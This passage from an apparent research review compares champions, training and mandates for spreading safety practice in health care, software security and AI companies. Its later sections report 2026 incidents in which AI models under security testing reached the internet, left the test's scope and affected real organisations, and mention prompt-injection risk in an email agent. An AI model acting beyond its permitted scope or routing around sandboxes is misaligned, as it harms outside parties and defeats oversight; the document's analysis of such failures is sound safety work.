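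In the five boosted units, local leaders had often spent years trying to improve practice against resistance. They could now cite the national programme when they asked for money, and tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was compulsory. A senior nurse elsewhere, interviewed by telephone, called the programme "merely a hook" for changes that staff already wanted to make.

Local influence could also work against safety. One junior doctor described inserting lines wearing only gloves because a consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else. A nurse explained that in a unit with seven consultants, one enthusiast could achieve little against six who dismissed the programme. An AI company could have the same problem if its most admired engineer thinks the isolation check is a waste of time. A rule may then be the only protection for a new colleague who wants to run it.

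These observations favour choosing champions from more than one profession, since nurses could correct junior doctors only when senior doctors supported them. The opinion-leader trials weakly support this too. The median gain was 11 points in three trials with leaders from several professions and 8.1 points in 11 trials with a single leader, but Flodgren and colleagues found no trial that compared the two directly.

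The observers spent limited time in each unit and did not systematically audit practice. They classified units by how much credit the staff gave the programme rather than by how much infections fell. One of the four researchers had also been the programme's senior clinical lead.

### Were infections already falling?

The infection figures don't establish that Michigan succeeded because peers led its programme, or that England failed because the government led its own. Michigan had no comparison group, so a background decline like England's could have gone unnoticed. If the English evaluators had also compared only the rates before and after, they would have reported a 60% fall and called the programme a success.

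Two later studies make it likely that the Michigan programme had some effect. One found that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 participating hospitals than in 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The other, a cluster randomised trial outside Michigan, found that hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the general decline. This trial is the best evidence that combining peer leadership, management support and measurement works, but it cannot show how much the peer leadership contributed, because the hospitals received the whole package.

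The English result may also understate the programme's effect, because units waiting to join could read its materials on a public website and some may have started early. Units also counted their own infections, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, which reports on the national surveillance system set up afterwards, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

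Less obviously, the earlier government pressure may already have worked. English units started with less than half of Michigan's infection rate, and the recommended practices were in wide use in all 19 units the researchers visited, including the two outside the programme. Staff resented years of targets and inspections, but these may have led them to wash their hands and change their equipment. Nobody can test this properly, because England had no national infection figures before 2009. But it fits the vaccination experiments, in which people resented a requirement and still intended to comply.

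### Substitutes or partners?

Opinion leaders can probably replace the weaker top-down measures. They did better than a lecture, a posted guideline and an audit that doctors ran on themselves, so a company that can use only one should probably choose opinion leaders. None of these studies compared them with an enforced procedure, and nothing here suggests that persuasion would work as well.

A mandate seems to need local advocates whenever staff can comply on paper without changing what they do. The English units all received the same training and instructions, and the biggest changes came where a credible senior doctor and senior nurses believed in the programme. This pattern comes from only 17 units, and enthusiastic leaders may simply work in places where change is easier.

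Champions seem to need authority most when the people they must persuade outrank them or don't want to listen. A nurse can interrupt a surgeon more easily if hospital rules call for it. Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, came to a similar view two years after his trial favoured opinion leaders. He argued that colleagues, regulations, payment and public pressure all influence doctors, and that together they achieve more than the sum of their separate effects.

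Lomas's claim that a leader and a rule make each other more effective is stronger than the trials support. If a leader adds 10 points and a rule adds 10, a gain of 20 from using both would mean only that neither weakens the other. Lomas's claim requires a gain of more than 20, and a trial could detect that only by comparing four groups: one with a leader, one with a rule, one with both and one with neither. The Hong Kong trial came closest, but it had only three groups, used a lecture in place of a rule, and had no group without either measure. On the present evidence, a company can reasonably use both approaches, but it should not count on each making the other more effective.

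## Do the findings hold in software security?

The findings hold in part. Many software companies have security champions, but nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether champions make software safer, so the best evidence on them comes from health care. The software experiments test instructions and rewards rather than champions. In one, developers found far more security flaws when the researchers told them to look for them, and adding a checklist made no measurable difference.

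Software security is the closest comparison to AI development because the staff, pressures and failures are so alike. Engineers who build sandboxes at an AI company write code, review colleagues' code and release it to a deadline, much as engineers elsewhere do. Gunnar Braun, a manager at the software company Synopsys, describes the effect of deadlines in ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem*. If a team has to choose between checking a program's input for attacks and making a cosmetic improvement for a key customer, he says, it will probably choose the improvement.

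The failures are also hard to see. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues point out in *Security Incentivization* (2026) that a system works both before and after someone secures it, so developers get little satisfaction from securing it. Similarly, a sandbox with an open connection runs its tests as smoothly as a closed one.

Persuasion can address only some of the causes of insecure software. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies in Germany, who blamed complexity, low security awareness and unsuitable processes, all made worse by a shortage of skilled staff. A champion can raise awareness, but usually only management can change a process or hire more people.

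### What a security champion does

*Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) defines a security champion as a developer who pays special attention to security and actively shares knowledge with the rest of the team. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), a survey of security practice at 130 companies, a company usually gives the role and extra training to a developer, tester or architect, who becomes the team's security expert. Champions help set up automated tools, decide which flaws to fix first and respond to incidents.

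Companies use champions largely because they have few security specialists. The 130 companies had about 268,000 developers, 3,600 central security staff and 7,400 champions, or about one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36.

These champions are appointed, and few companies seem to look for opinion leaders. Only eight of the 130 had a practice of finding new champions by observing staff, and even that differs from asking colleagues whom they consult.

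### What researchers know about champions

*Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023) reviews 11 primary studies and draws from them 14 steps and 32 actions for setting up a champions programme.

The same four researchers then surveyed 73 champions and carried out 11 interviews at Visma, a large Norwegian software house (Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues, 2023, *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*). Champions who had volunteered differed notably from those the company had assigned, in their motivation and in how they described their tasks. A company that has both kinds of champion may therefore be running two different programmes. The researchers also found problems with how Visma onboarded, communicated with and trained its champions. Training is a weakness in health care too, where few trials taught champions how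 to persuade people.

Both projects set out to describe champions' programmes, not to test whether they make code safer. Nguyen-Duc and colleagues write that little is known about how effective champions are.

### The 25% figure

In *BSIMM14*, companies with a champions programme scored 25% higher on a maturity scale than companies without one. Assessors interview about 20 people at a company, then count how many of 126 security activities it carries out. The 80 companies with champions carried out 13 more activities on average than the 50 without.

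The survey's scorecard implies an average of about 46 activities across all 130 companies, which would put the two groups at about 51 and 38. The difference of 13 is 25% of 51 but 34% of 38, so the published percentage seems to understate the gap. The cause of the gap is harder to determine.

Some of the gap exists by definition, because three of the 126 activities are creating a group of champions, training them and finding new ones. Older security programmes also score higher and are more likely to have champions. Among companies assessed more than once, 78% had champions, compared with 52% of those on their first assessment. Champions may have helped these companies do more, or companies may appoint champions once they are already doing a lot.

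This is hard to settle from the assessments. Weir, Migues and colleagues (2021) analysed 12 years of the same data in *Infiltrating Security into Development* and note that each assessment records which activities a company has, but not when it adopted them. A better test would be to check whether the scores of companies with repeat assessments rose faster after they appointed champions.

Black Duck acknowledges in the survey's appendix that it lacks the data to separate cause from effect, but its marketing was less careful. In a company blog post also titled *BSIMM14*, Freeman (2023) wrote that the decision to run a champions programme "has a measurable impact on total BSIMM scores". Braun, who worked for the business before it was renamed Black Duck, told ITPro that teams with champions score 25% higher, although the survey compared companies, not teams. The business also sells the assessments,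 and its sales sheet, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, offers each customer a scorecard to show executives and the board.

Even a real effect on the score would show only that companies do more about security, since the score doesn't count flaws in their software. Santos and colleagues found a similar pattern in health care, where champions were linked to more adoption by organisations, but their link to what staff did was less certain.

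### Telling reviewers to look for security flaws

In code review, one developer reads another's changes before they become part of the product. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years' professional experience, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

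Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another read that the researchers were interested in security and saw a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one with seven, all relevant to this code.

| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 flaw |
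|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed). Reviewers without the instruction found 8 flaws and missed 58, a detection rate of 12%. The three groups with the instruction together found 127 and missed 107, a rate of 54%, so they were about four and a half times as likely to find a flaw.

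That is still a gain of 42 percentage points, nearly four times the median gain for opinion leaders in health care. But the two figures measure different things, because the reviewers did one task in a study, minutes after reading the instruction, while the health-care trials usually followed doctors and nurses for months. Of the 522 people who opened the online experiment, 357 never finished it, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

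The reviewers' explanations suggest why such a small prompt helped. Some in the group without instructions had focused on whether the code was readable and well organised. Three thought finding such flaws was not their responsibility, including one who expected "some separate security assessment". An engineer at an AI company could similarly assume that someone else had checked the sandbox.

Even among reviewers who received the instruction, 38% missed the MD5 flaw, and the reason they gave most often was lack of knowledge. An instruction can't supply that knowledge, so training may be useful for these reviewers.

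Experiments on writing code support the same conclusion. Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and colleagues, who asked 40 computer science students to build a system that stores passwords. None of the 20 who were given no security instruction stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were told to store them securely achieved some level of security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) adds that in one of these experiments, students who understood security did not always produce a secure solution. Phishing training had a similar result, as people who could describe the warning signs still clicked.

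The instruction had a larger effect on the reviewers than a similar request had on doctors in the Canadian maternity trial. There, mailing doctors a guideline with a letter asking them to follow it changed little. Timing may explain the difference, because the reviewers read their instruction immediately before the task it applied to. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers still follow such a prompt at their hundredth review.

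#### Why the checklist added nothing

Neither checklist clearly improved on the instruction alone, and only 32 of the 76 people who had one found it helpful. This resembles the result in Ontario, but the explanation that surgical teams ticked boxes without doing the checks fits less well here, because the website warned reviewers about items they had skipped and the researchers excluded people who ignored the whole list.

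The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the checklist. By a standard calculation, the comparison between reviewers with and without one has a margin of error of about 19 points. The experiment also had no group that received a checklist without being told to think about security, so a checklist might still help reviewers who haven't been told to.

Surgical checklists may also work partly by making people talk to each other, as the briefings in the veterans' hospitals did. A reviewer working alone at a screen doesn't get that benefit. A checklist might therefore help more in a release review where two engineers question each other than it did in this experiment.

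### Rewarding teams for fewer security problems

Rass and colleagues tested a reward in a university course in Austria. Over a semester, 84 undergraduates in 14 teams built multiplayer games for Android phones in three stages. The reward was up to 20 bonus points on top of the course's 200, enough to raise a student's mark by a full grade, although the paper's subtitle mentions micropayments.

For eight teams, the bonus depended on reducing the problems that automated security scanners found, and for the other six, on general code quality. Every team saw its security scan results, so the researchers could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of feedback.

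Issue density, the number of problems per line of code, was measured at the end of each stage. The bonus depended on the ratio of a team's new density to its previous one. A team that went from 10 problems per 100 lines to 4 would have a ratio of 0.4, and each member would earn 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 of the 10 points available for that stage.

Median density was 5 problems per 100 lines in the teams with the security bonus and 8 in the others, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.034). The difference was no longer significant once Rass and colleagues accounted for project stage and separated the phone app from the server behind it.

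A bigger problem is that the gap in density was already about as large in the first stage, when nobody could earn a bonus, as it was later. Students knew that a bonus was coming, so some teams may have started early, but the two groups may also have differed from the beginning. The researchers assigned two existing course sections to each condition rather than assigning students at random, and only one of the four instructors taught in both conditions.

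Scanner results are also an imperfect measure of security, because scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Some of the problems they counted were about general code quality. A team could have earned points by planting flaws early and removing them later, although the researchers saw no obvious sign of this.

The experiment therefore only weakly supports rewards, and the chocolates in the Swiss phishing trial did not increase reporting either. The experiment does show that a company can calculate such a score cheaply and automatically.

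### Requirements in software companies

No experiment in software tests an enforced procedure, but *BSIMM14* shows how often companies have one. Of the 130 companies in the survey, 118 had security checkpoints in their development process, but only 71 enforced them and tracked exceptions. Code review was mandatory for all projects at 74 companies, up about 68% over four editions of the survey.

Black Duck credits automation with making this possible, since a company should not require work that its staff can't keep up with. That fits the flu vaccination figures, in which coverage was higher where employers offered the injection at work. Weir and colleagues also found that security specialists were policing developers less than before, and software may have taken over some of that job.

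Legal mandates seem to change what companies do, as New York's sepsis mandate changed what hospitals did. Black Duck (2026) reports that nearly 30% more companies now produce lists of the components in their software, and attributes the rise to new regulations in the European Union and the United States. But nobody has shown that the products became safer, whereas the effect of New York's mandate could be measured by counting deaths.

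The same report, which covers 111 companies, suggests that developers' work is changing in ways that make review more important. More companies are ranking risks to decide where they can safely use AI-written code. Black Duck's chief executive, Jason Schmitt, warns that such code can look polished and still contain serious flaws. In the code-review experiment, reviewers who received no instruction tended to judge code by how well organised it was, a standard that polished but flawed code would pass.

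## How do AI companies spread safety practice now, and whom does it reach?

Microsoft, a well-documented case, combines champions, training and enforced reviews, which each reach different people. Training reaches nearly every employee, though often only as a course to finish. Reviews reach teams that want to release something. In interview studies at other companies, specialist ethics staff mostly reached colleagues who were already interested. Microsoft's figures count activity and don't measure whether staff now work differently. The most direct evidence on changing uninterested staff comes from an experiment with only 29 people.

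### Microsoft's champions and the people above them

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a chain that runs from the company's leaders to its product groups. A Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds oversight meetings every quarter. Its members are vice presidents from every area of the business, including engineering and sales. Selected leaders in each division put policy changes into practice. Champions in the product groups offer expertise and help teams follow the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for developing and using AI.

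These champions work within a system of rules, which gives them more authority than an enthusiast acting alone. Local leaders in the English intensive care units that improved had similar backing, because they could tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was compulsory. Microsoft does not say how many champions it has, how it chooses them, how much time they get or whether colleagues already went to them for advice. Without those details, it is unclear whether the champions resemble the opinion leaders in the health-care trials or the volunteers in a typical champions programme.

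More than 80 Microsoft employees from over 30 teams helped to rewrite the Standard over the past year. The veterans' hospitals similarly let staff write their own surgical checklists. But most Microsoft employees will be given a Standard that other people wrote.

### What 99% completion means

Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of Trust Code, its business conduct course, in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. Microsoft does not call the course compulsory, but a voluntary course would be unlikely to reach 99%.

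That figure is only on the lowest rung of the ladder described in the first section. At UC San Diego Health, staff who had recently taken the compulsory security course were no less likely to click on phishing emails.

Other training at Microsoft is closer to people's jobs. In 2026 the company introduced separate learning paths for different roles. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modelling for AI agents, which means working out in advance how somebody could attack or misuse a system that acts on its own. A programme for data scientists and machine-learning staff has held more than 45 sessions on responsible AI since January 2026, with over 4,000 attendees, though some people may have been counted more than once. These courses are probably more likely to change what engineers do, because they teach a task that engineers can use in their next project, but they reach a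 small fraction of Microsoft's staff.

Some of the larger training totals include people outside the company. Microsoft says on its summary page for the report that it has trained nearly 20,000 people in responsible AI, but that figure includes policymakers and customers as well as engineers.

### Reviews before release

Sensitive Use reviews, one of Microsoft's two main kinds of review, cover AI systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft carried out more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, out of more than 1,900 since 2019. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

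One of these reviews covered Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in the text that the agent reads. The product team then tested for those risks. Cowork now asks the user to approve any action that sends or changes something, unless the user has already given permission. The review plausibly improved the product, but the team might have added the approval step anyway.

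The second kind of review covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Nearly 2,500 products and features went through it in the same 12 months. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software assigns the requirements that apply. This helps people who know little about AI risk, and it saves specialists from examining every minor feature as closely as a major one.

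However, a team whose answers describe its product carelessly, or a little too favourably, could receive lighter requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to this process, but publishes no figure for how often the answers are wrong. Ontario's surgical checklists had a similar weakness, because hospital staff recorded their own compliance.

Microsoft also describes the 2,500 cases in two ways, as pre-release reviews and as cases that teams submitted "to receive guidance from experts". Teams could ignore that guidance unless the reviewers also had the power to stop a launch. The table below treats the reviews as an enforced procedure because Microsoft says that its central process verifies before release that teams have dealt with the risks.

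| What Microsoft does | Approach | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions in product groups | Champions | None | |
| Trust Code course | Training, apparently mandatory | 99% of employees | Completions |
| Sessions for data scientists | Training | More than 4,000 attendees | Attendance |
| Sensitive Use reviews | Enforced procedure | More than 450 in a year | Cases |
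| Generative AI reviews | Enforced procedure | Nearly 2,500 in a year | Cases |

None of these figures measures an effect. A review process that approved all 2,500 products unchanged would produce the same total as one that sent 500 of them back for repairs. Microsoft does not report how many launches its reviews delayed, altered or stopped, which would be more useful. Even that number would be ambiguous, since a fall in rejections might mean that teams had learned to build safer products or that reviewers had become less strict.

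Anthropic's accounts of its 2026 incidents focus more on how particular controls failed than on the company's overall structure. For example, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults in its training environments as false alarms. Such details help an outsider judge whether a review works, because they show what the reviewers missed.

### Companies that use AI instead of building it

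Microsoft's rules now have a separate chapter for AI applications it buys from other companies. Before using one, a team must check its intended uses and limitations, assess what could go wrong in the planned setting, and record the result in an internal register. The rules prohibit some uses. People who supervise an application must be suitably trained and able to override or stop it.

Microsoft also describes how it uses its own products. It tried GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, with a few teams before offering it more widely. Copilot's code goes through the usual checks, including review by a colleague and automated tests. Human resources advisers read and finalise AI-drafted replies to employees' questions. The team behind a customer-service agent runs automated tests and halts deployment if the agent falls below the required standard.

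All three examples attach a safety step to work that staff already do. An engineer who has never thought about responsible AI still has to get a colleague's approval before changing the code. Microsoft's examples also advertise its products, and the company gives no figures on how often the checks catch a mistake.

Smaller companies may have nobody to build such a system. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) cite earlier research which found that often only large technology companies can afford responsible AI staff, while smaller ones rely on free information or outside consultants. A hospital or law firm that buys an AI assistant may therefore have to find its champions among staff who already have full-time jobs.

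### When advocates had to do it themselves

Before companies had formal programmes, much of this work depended on volunteers. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, the year Microsoft wrote the first version of its Standard. Eleven of the 26 worked on responsible AI outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. The researchers recruited interviewees through recommendations from their own contacts, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States, so the sample doesn't show how common volunteering was in the industry.

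Most of the organisations acted only under pressure from the media or regulators. Some interviewees took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. In several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and only their findings persuaded management to create a full-time team.

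The volunteers were much like the ideal champion that Miech and colleagues described, who keeps pushing without recognition or pay. Rakova and colleagues found that some volunteers risked their careers, and many struggled to get credit for the work in their performance reviews. A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, although the researchers don't say why.

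#### Launches, targets and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning but not on responsible AI. They approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed some of the people with the most to say.

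Product teams were mostly friendly, but they agreed to help more readily than they changed their products. Managers judged them on launches and targets such as revenue or number of users, and it was hard to prove that an ethics measure had prevented a loss. Companies also reorganised teams often, and one interviewee had three bosses during a three-month internship.

Frequent reorganisation is a problem for champions, whose influence depends on people knowing and trusting them, but it would not affect a check built into the launch software. An opinion leader chosen by her colleagues could be working with strangers within months. The health-care trials offer little guidance on this, but a company that reorganises often may have to repeat its survey of influential staff more often than a hospital would.

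Advocates also took personal risks. One man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected that he would have to expose any serious problem himself, without protection. Interviewees thought the pressure was often greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. If speaking up can damage a career, few employees may volunteer, and those who do may leave.

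#### Advocates who wanted a mandate

Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted management to require ethics work early in a product's development. Teams often came to these interviewees just before a launch, when a major change would mean missing the deadline. A few interviewees worked at companies that already required an assessment at the start and sent sensitive products to a committee, and most of them approved of this. They expected a checklist to bring a product to the attention of someone who could fix it, not to fix the product itself.

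It isn't surprising that people with little authority wanted more. Product managers might have described the same reviews as slow or pointless, but the researchers interviewed few people on the product side. They also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies through their own networks. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some specialists were unknown to the people whose decisions they most needed to influence.

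Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that some of these problems persisted as the teams became more established. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 professionals at eight US companies, five that mainly served businesses and three that ran social media. One interviewee's team had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to look for product teams to work with.

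The teams that agreed often had a member who was already personally interested in ethics or fairness. This is the expected failure described in the first section, where champions mainly reach the people who need them least. The study can't show how large the problem was, because the researchers didn't count the product teams that cooperated or compare them with those that didn't.

Specialists had more lasting success when they became part of the normal process. Ahlawat and colleagues mention defined release procedures, compulsory documentation and tools that many products could share. Specialists could also persuade product teams by presenting a concern as a legal compliance or product quality issue. Concerns that fitted neither category were harder to act on, so the researchers concluded that companies were doing a narrow minimum.

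### Legal duties that reach staff

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed expected regulation, especially with fines, to make company leaders take the subject seriously. They also worried about rules that treated every company alike, such as one requiring all platforms to collect demographic information about their users. This information might help detect unfair treatment, but collecting it would also create a large store of sensitive data.

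Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to do their best to ensure that the people operating them had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing this duty, so companies need to check the current wording.

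The original wording did not prescribe a specific course or test. A company might have tried to meet it by buying everyone an online course, which the phishing trials suggest would change little. It could also have taught each group the skills it needed, such as showing nurses how to check AI-drafted letters.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers staff behaviour in more detail. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is meant for developers of the most advanced models. One of its measures is to promote a healthy "risk culture". Examples include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, employees being free to challenge decisions about serious risks, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Another example is an anonymous survey of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.

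A survey of this kind would give a company information that course completions can't. If 99% of engineers had finished a course but only half knew where to report a concern, management would know that the course had failed to teach something basic. Survey answers are still weaker evidence than records of what people did, and some employees may doubt that an internal survey is anonymous.

### Staff who think responsible AI has nothing to do with them

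*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies non-champions, the people champions tend to miss. In 2023 the researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI practices. They also spoke individually with seven people, including data scientists and members of the governance team leading the effort.

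The governance team did much of what a good champions programme might do. It wrote templates with step-by-step instructions, provided training, coached data scientists and checked on their progress. The data scientists largely ignored the material. One filled in the part of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

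One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation mandated them, but when managers asked for the work directly, staff did the minimum required. The organisation therefore saw both failures predicted in the first section. Its champions did not persuade uninterested staff, and its managers' instructions produced paperwork.

This case tested neither approach at its best. The governance team was separate from the project teams, so its members may not have been people data scientists would consult. The templates did not block projects the way an enforced procedure would. Nahar and colleagues observed only one organisation, and worked from notes because they did not have permission to record.

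#### Stories about a person's own project

Nahar and colleagues suspected that staff had grown used to news stories about cases such as biased hiring software. Data scientists who worked on something else could conclude that responsible AI was about race and gender and did not concern them. The researchers therefore built a system that used a language model to write stories about harm that each participant's own project could cause. They call these "sticky stories", after a marketing book on why some ideas are memorable.

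In one example, an AI system schedules lift repairs in an office building. A disabled employee is the only person who uses the accessible lift, so the system learns that the lift is rarely used and keeps postponing its repairs until it breaks down with him inside.

To write such a story, the system takes a description of the project and lists the people it could affect, including some developers could easily overlook. It generates many stories, rewrites them to be less predictable and more concrete, and selects the two with the most serious harm. For comparison, the researchers produced plain stories of similar length with a single request to the same model. In a check of 240 stories, mostly by an AI judge, 78% of the vivid stories were surprising, compared with 35% of the plain ones. Slightly fewer of the vivid stories were relevant (89% against 98%), partly because some were too dramatic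 to be believable.

#### The experiment with 29 practitioners

Nahar and colleagues recruited people who worked on machine learning, most of whom were not champions. They advertised the study as one about evaluating models in general, since people uninterested in responsible AI would be unlikely to volunteer for a study of it. They also screened out applicants who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI.

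Each person completed two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment form for a project of their own, listing possible harms and ways to prevent them. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second part, the researchers randomly assigned them plain or vivid stories. The published averages imply that 13 people saw plain stories and 16 saw vivid ones.

| Average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
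|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first part, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

On average, people who saw vivid stories spent twice as long on the second part as people who saw plain ones, and listed about one more harm each. The paper's introduction gives a tenfold difference in time, which does not match these averages. The vivid group also added more than four times as many new categories of harm. For example, someone who had considered only unreliable service might add stereotyping.

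The kind of story seemed to matter most for people who weren't already committed. Nahar and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds among the five participants they classed as champions. Seven others did responsible AI work mainly because their employers required it. The three of these who saw plain stories continued to list obvious harms and routine remedies, while the four who saw vivid ones thought more deeply about their projects. The groups are far too small for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a company with compulsory assessments could improve the answers by changing what people read just before they fill in the form.

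This resembles the code-review experiment, in which a short instruction just before the task helped developers find many more security flaws. In both cases, the prompt reached people when they could use it, unlike a course taken months earlier.

#### What the experiment leaves open

A longer session is not necessarily better. People may have spent more time because the vivid stories were harder to follow, or because they were describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher. The extra categories of harm are better evidence, but the researchers wrote the vivid stories to cover a range of harm types, drawn partly from the same earlier study they later used to classify the answers. Some participants may have listed a new category only because they had just read about it.

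The group that later saw vivid stories was already quicker on the first part, but the difference in time remained large after the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone did the part without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between the parts, but not the gap between the groups on the second part.

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the 29 participants and received nine replies. The six respondents who had seen vivid stories described changes such as stricter data labelling or expert review of data quality. The three who had seen plain stories described little action. People who had done nothing may have been less likely to reply, and nobody checked the reported changes or measured whether the participants' AI systems became safer.

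It is also unclear how long the effect would last. A story about a trapped employee may be startling the first time, but an engineer who sees two such stories with every assessment could learn to skip them. Companies could test whether true stories, like the Josie King story used in the Michigan programme, hold people's attention longer. For example, a champion at an AI company could describe an open connection that a colleague had found the previous month, if the colleague agreed.

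## Which approach suits evaluation discipline and red teaming?

Enforced procedures mostly suit evaluation discipline, because software can check its most important steps, such as cutting a test environment off from the internet. Red teaming depends more on imagination and judgement. A rule can ensure that it happens, but doing it well takes skilled people and probably colleagues who teach one another.

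The main evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute each disclosed security tests in which AI models had reached real systems. These case reports describe what went wrong and what the organisations changed, but they cannot show whether enforced procedures, training or champions work best.

### Which steps software can check

A test of an AI model has five steps. Staff plan the test, isolate the environment, run the test, read the transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) and report their findings. Software can check part of every step, but some of those parts matter more than others.

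| Step | What software can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the instructions name the permitted targets | Whether the test is worth its risks |
| Isolate | Whether the test machines can reach the internet | Whether a particular test needs internet access |
| Run | Whether traffic leaves the permitted network | Whether an alert is a false alarm |
| Read the transcripts | Whether the search covered every run | What the model was trying to do |
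| Report | Whether someone filed a report after an alert | Whether an oddity that set off no alert matters |

Isolation is the easiest step to automate. A script on the test machine tries to open an outside web page, and the launch software blocks the test if the page loads. An engineer cannot forget this check or do it carelessly. Forgotten checks are a problem of memory and attention, which the review of care-home champions suggested champions are poorly suited to solve.

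Planning is more mixed. In tests of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the fictional company the models had to attack shared its name with a real website. Software could look up every invented name before a test begins and list the tasks that no model has ever solved. The test behind OpenAI's July incident had 198 such tasks out of 898, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as a substantial contributor to the incident. But only an expert can tell whether an unsolved task is difficult or broken. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because models that cannot solve a task often look for other ways to complete it.

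Passing an isolation check doesn't prove that an environment is safe. OpenAI had tested and approved its sandbox, but a service inside it had unknown flaws. A script that looks for an open connection would have caught Anthropic's problem but probably missed OpenAI's.

### Organisational causes of the 2026 incidents

Anthropic attributes the open connection in its partner Irregular's test environment to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but does not explain which company assumed what. It later admitted that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the environment. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, so nobody noticed the open connection for about six months.

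The fault also affected OpenAI. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had given OpenAI's models internet access, as OpenAI (2026) reported the following week. Both customers seem to have trusted Irregular to isolate the environment. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*).

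OpenAI's other incident, which it disclosed on 21 July, took place on its own infrastructure. The company already used software to monitor models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the tests involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One team had noticed early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what that team had seen.

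The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different problem, because it had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice for security tests. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), an Anthropic model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI thinks one cause may have been that the instructions never explained how the models could use the internet. An isolation check would not have helped, because the connection was intentional and the mistake was in the plan itself.

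AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The contrast with six months at Irregular suggests that live monitoring matters a lot, although the tests differed in other ways. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

#### The transcripts that the search missed

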